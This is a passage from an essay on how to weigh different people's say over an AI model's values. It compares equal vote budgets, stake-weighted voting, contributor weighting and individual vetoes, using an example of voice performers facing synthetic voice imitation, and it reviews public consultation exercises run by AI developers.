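A budget of votes would help. Goodin mentions schemes that give everyone the same number of points each year to divide among decisions. Suppose everyone had 100 points and the ten performers spent all of theirs, 1,000 in total, on voice imitation. The other 990 people could outvote them by spending two points each, but not by spending one. People would have a reason not to exaggerate, because a point spent on voices is not available for anything else.

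Goodin and Ana Tanasoca defended a similar equal budget in 2014. Angell and Huseby object that it treats equal votes as an end in itself, without regard to why people need them. A performer who was also seriously ill would have to choose between defending her voice and influencing the medical advice she relied on, even though her illness would not reduce her need to defend her voice.

Goodin concedes that a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, may need to weight votes by people's interests. A panel that met only to decide about synthetic voices would be such a body.

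### A say in proportion to the stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would distribute power over every decision in proportion to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the decision affects her interests, which they define as how well her life goes, not only how much money she has. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself increase her stake.

They argue that this rule shows people more respect than equal votes do. When one group has far more to lose, equal votes let people with little at stake overrule it. They also think proportional power is more common than it appears. Every national election gives citizens a full vote and most foreigners none, on the rough assumption that the outcome matters more to citizens.

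Their main formal result concerns choices between two options, x and y. Each person's vote has this weight:

weight of person i = | f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)) |

Here Iᵢ(x) measures how well off person i would be under option x. The function f can give extra importance to gains and losses among the worst-off, and the vertical bars make each person's voting weight positive whether they gain or lose. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the higher total of f across the population always wins, because the weighted votes for an option add up to the gains in f it would bring and the weighted votes against it add up to the losses.

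In the example, f leaves the numbers unchanged. Allowing imitation would bring gains of 396 and losses of 500, reducing total wellbeing by 104. Because the weighted votes always rank options by a total, they also cannot produce the cycles that majority votes can produce in Condorcet's paradox.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote still has a purpose when someone already knows the stakes this precisely, because the weights record how much a decision matters to a person but not which way she wants it to go. An outsider could likewise tell that voice imitation matters a great deal to a narrator without knowing whether she dreads it or hopes to license her voice.

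The choice of f can change the result. Suppose f is the square root and everyone starts with 100 units. Each performer would fall to 50 units, so her weight would be 10 − 7.07 = 2.93, and the ten performers would have about 29.3 votes in total. The other 990 people would have 19.8, so the performers would win by a wider margin than before. But if the other 990 started with only 25 units each, perhaps because they were too poor to afford narrated books, they would have 39.4 votes and imitation would win.

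Angell and Huseby think this builds too much into the voting rule. People disagree about how much priority the worst-off should have, and whoever chooses f settles that question before anyone votes. Angell and Huseby would weight votes only by how much a decision affects each person's interests. Their objection seems right, but their own rule has some of the same problem, since they also want to give more importance to the interests of people who have little control over their lives.

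Another of their objections is less convincing. They say that on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, a person barely affected by a decision could have a larger stake than one whose life plans depend on it, simply because the first is slightly worse off. But the formula normally gives a barely affected person a small weight unless she is extremely badly off.

The size of the population is a more serious problem. If 1,251 people, rather than 990, each gained 0.4 units, their votes would total just over 500 and the performers would lose. A popular chatbot has so many users that their tiny gains could outweigh almost any harm to a small group. Proportional votes protect the performers in a town of 1,000 people but probably wouldn't in a world market.

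Mark Warren, who also has a chapter in Fung and Gray's collection, offers a partial solution. He would count only effects on people's ability to develop their capacities and govern their own lives, and would ignore trivial matters such as failing to get into a new film. On this view, most listeners' wish for a wider choice of voices would probably not count. The need for a synthetic voice would count for someone who had lost her speech through illness, though she would rarely need a particular performer's voice.

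Stake-weighted votes might also favour the rich. If a voice product were worth billions of dollars to its developer, the developer could claim the largest stake. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money does not always mean a strong interest, and that a poor community's way of life can matter more than a billionaire's investment. This is persuasive about the developer's shareholders, most of whom would live much as before if one product failed, but less so about its employees, who could lose their jobs just as performers could.

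### Extra say for contributors

Companies usually give shareholders votes in proportion to their shares. A contributor could argue that she invested her writing, voice or labour in a model as shareholders invest money, and that people who make something together should decide together what it does. This reasoning is natural for a small project. If twelve neighbours build a playground, those who did the digging can reasonably expect to help write its rules.

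But shareholders get votes partly because they lose money when the company does badly, not only because they invested. Someone whose explanation of how to bleed a radiator was used to train a chatbot loses nothing when it gives bad advice about divorce. The neighbours' rules would mostly affect their own children, whereas a chatbot's values affect millions of people who had no part in making it.

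Contributors could also argue that their knowledge entitles them to more say. A rater who has read thousands of chatbot answers may recognise a harmful one sooner than most voters. John Stuart Mill made a comparable case in the nineteenth century for giving educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme because they think knowledge does not give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should influence decisions by persuading voters with reasons. A developer could follow this advice by inviting raters to tell a public panel what they had seen, without giving the raters extra votes.

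If votes were weighted by contribution, a few prolific posters could outvote everyone else. Suppose ten members of a forum with 1,000 members wrote 60% of its posts. Together they could outvote the other 990 on every question, including questions that had nothing to do with the forum. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was also vulnerable to a small group of prolific users. Weighting votes this way would also give anyone who wanted more votes a reason to fill forums with text. Shapley values would give each repetitive post less credit, but they measure only how useful the data is for the developer's test.

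A developer could instead give every contributor one vote, no matter how much they had posted. That would stop the ten from dominating. But it would also be close to giving everyone who writes on the internet an equal say, which would largely abandon the idea that contribution deserves a reward.

Training data is unrepresentative too. About half of websites are in English, but fewer than one person in five speaks it. Weighting votes by text would therefore give English speakers power far out of proportion to their numbers. Baum notes that an AI system that combines the values of people now alive will underrepresent Indigenous peoples whose populations were reduced by genocide. Weighting by contribution could make this worse, because survivors whose languages were suppressed by governments have often left little text online.

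Some people are missing from the data. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, as Baum observes, and future generations cannot have contributed anything. He thinks excluding children may do limited harm if their parents have a say, because parents care about them. He worries more about future people, whom the living tend to discount. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the votes of people who cannot represent themselves to suitable trustees, but if votes were weighted by contribution, a trustee for an unborn child would have none to cast.

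Even real contributors may have less say than they expect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a voter with one vote facing three others with two votes each. Any two of the others form a majority, so the single vote can never change the result. The performers' 20% in the earlier example likewise has no effect as long as the suppliers of the other 80% vote together.

Knowing who contributed to a model's training is more useful for finding people to consult than for deciding how many votes each person gets. A company that has trained on narrators' recordings, for example, knows of a group that voice imitation might harm, and it may have their names. It could ask them what they stand to lose, then ask the same question of narrators whose recordings it never used.

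### A veto over one's own voice and words

Some decisions should not go to a vote. *Self Determination and the All Affected Principle* quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice deeply affects all four, along with anyone else who hoped to marry one of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

The case for a veto over one's own voice is similar. Listeners might enjoy hearing a performer read any book they choose, but their disappointment if she refuses does not entitle them to a share in the decision. Goodin, who wants votes to reach across national borders, also accepts a private sphere into which majorities should not intrude.

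This veto is harder to derive from people's stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey defend individual rights as a special case of their rule, on which a person should have all the power over a matter if only she has a stake in it. This works for freedom of thought but not quite for voice imitation, because 990 other people have something to gain. A performer who wants a veto has to rely instead on the argument that she has authority over her own voice, which holds however many people would benefit.

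In the example, giving each performer a veto would replace one collective decision with ten individual ones. If seven performers refused and three agreed, the model could imitate those three, and listeners would get some of the extra choice they wanted. The three could also set a price. Nobody would have to measure anyone's gains or losses, and the result would be the same in a population of a billion.

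A veto could stop too much, however. A politician might use one to suppress satire, as the Danish drafters recognised when they wrote an exception for it. A veto over the use of someone's words should be even narrower than one over the use of their voice. Justin Brewer should be able to keep his confidential conversation out of a model, and a forum poster should be able to stop a chatbot from attributing invented statements to her. But she should not be able to forbid a model from using facts she has explained, because that would let her control what other people may learn.

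A veto also does not protect a performer from competition. Suppose 40 of the 50 units each performer would lose come from lost work, and a developer replaces her with a synthetic voice that resembles nobody. Her veto then saves her only the other 10 units. It does not settle whether to allow the new voice, because that question is no longer about one person's voice. If listeners liked the new voice just as much, a stake-weighted vote would reject it by 400 to 396, and a very small measurement error could reverse the result.

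She has the same claim as anyone else to a say in the rest of what the model does, from discussing abortion to advising someone thinking of leaving a marriage.

### Whom actual exercises include

Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, starting from everyone now alive. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) states that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Programmers contribute more to such a system than any forum poster, so if building it earns no extra votes, supplying it with text surely earns none either. The essay also describes itself as already obsolete, and nobody has built such a system.

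Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that, under the proposal, a few people with strong preferences can outweigh many with weak ones. A minority that cared deeply about protecting animals could prevail, for example, if most other people gained little from harming animals. The ten performers might prevail in the same way. A later suggestion came closer to rewarding contribution, but only contributions of money, not text or voices. It would have given the project's donors a yes-or-no veto over the whole process, weighted by the share of their income they had given.

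Developers have tried simpler methods. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who roughly matched the country in age, sex, income and region. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals using Polis, the software the choirs later used for their licence poll. Anthropic turned the popular proposals into a list of principles and trained a small model on it. About half of these principles overlapped with the company's own.

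This gave participants far more influence than most people have had over a model, but they took part as members of the American public. Someone in Nairobi who had labelled Anthropic's data would not have been eligible. Participants also voted on each statement separately with equal votes, so a group with much to lose from one rule could not gain votes on it by offering support on another. Polis can look for statements that several opinion groups accept, which helps minorities whose views form a visible cluster, but ten performers among 1,000 people would probably be too few to form one.

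In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible chatbot answers. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then adopted some of the changes suggested by the comparison and rejected others. In 2026 Anthropic published a study based on interviews with about 81,000 Claude users about what they wanted from AI. The sample was large, but choosing participants from a product's users leaves out anyone who avoids the product, including performers who do so because they object to how companies train AI.

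None of these exercises invited people because their work had helped to train a model. Research follows the same pattern. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 on how models can represent disagreement. They sort the people whose preferences a model should reflect into whole populations, countries or regions, and social or demographic subgroups, with no category for contributors. Among the works that met their stricter criteria, they counted 17 uses of countries or regions, 14 of subgroups and 7 of whole populations.

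Of the approaches these sources describe, ComPO comes closest to giving contributors a say over a model's values. It adapts a model to the preferences of particular online communities, so a forum's members could influence the model as a group. But the method predicts what a community would like and gives its members no power to decide anything. The choir experiment did consult people because they were contributors, but about the licence for their recordings, not about how a chatbot should behave.

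This omission is less unfair than it may sound, because if contributors have no special claim to decide a model's values, a representative sample of the people the model affects is a reasonable group to ask. The more serious fault is that samples designed to match a whole population include very few people from small groups with a lot to lose. A developer could correct this by inviting more performers to discussions of synthetic voices, or more nurses to discussions of medical advice, and reporting their answers separately.

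Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, would put fewer questions to the public. They think developers should aim for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, because people often reward flattery and repeat mistakes. Public preferences would then guide matters such as tone and choices between legitimate values. This would stop a majority from voting for a falsehood, but it would not settle the performers' case, because a labeled imitation can be honest, and lawful in many countries, and still deprive a narrator of her living.

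### Who would measure the stakes

The simplest way to find out how much people have at stake is to ask them. Goodin warns that this would encourage people to exaggerate to get more votes. If each of the 990 listeners exaggerated only modestly, reporting a gain of 0.6 units instead of 0.4, they would have 594 votes and would defeat the performers.

The developer could estimate the stakes, since it knows how people use its product, but it profits from the result. Baum describes how a designer can manipulate each part of a collective decision by counting only allies, asking loaded questions or grouping people in ways that favor the result it wants. A company that wanted to allow imitation could define the people affected as its subscribers. It could ask them whether they want more voices, without saying whose voices would be imitated. It could also average the performers' losses with those of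 a million other creative workers, most of whom never use their voices professionally.

A public body would have less to gain financially, but a government could use the same power against its opponents. It might decide, for example, that exiled journalists had no stake in how a chatbot described their country. Even an honest official would need private information. A performer might have to disclose her earnings, her contracts and perhaps her health to prove that she could lose 50 units. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting such data might invade people's privacy too much.

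Rough bands would require less information, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not insist on exact proportions. But the choice of bands can decide the outcome. In the example, a performer's stake is 125 times a listener's. If each performer had 100 votes and each listener had one, the performers would win by 1,000 to 990. If each performer had 50, they would lose by 990 to 500. Someone who wanted a particular outcome could get it by choosing a ratio that looked sensible.

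Strong preferences can also be malicious. Arbital describes a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in one way of bargaining over a future AI's goals. If the parties cannot agree, the procedure picks one person at random to decide everything. Suppose 99% of people would choose an outcome worth 1 to each of them, while the other 1% would choose one worth −100 to each of the 99%. For the 99%, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing. The hostile 1% could therefore demand everything in return for doing no harm.

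Nobody is proposing this procedure for chatbots, but any rule that gives more weight to stronger interests needs a way to exclude the wish to hurt people. Angell and Huseby assume that a moral filter will exclude it. Somebody has to design that filter, and a dishonest designer could label an inconvenient group's interests malicious. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue more generally that combining people's views cannot replace moral judgment and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is hard to see.

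A developer can make these judgments visible by publishing the list of affected groups and their weights before the vote, and by letting people challenge both through a body it does not control. On a few questions, it could replace numerical weights with a requirement for two majorities, one among everyone affected and one among the group with most to lose. The ten performers could then block a general permission to imitate their voices, however many listeners wanted it. Other groups would soon ask for the same protection, and the independent body would have to refuse some of them, because otherwise almost any group could block a change to the model.
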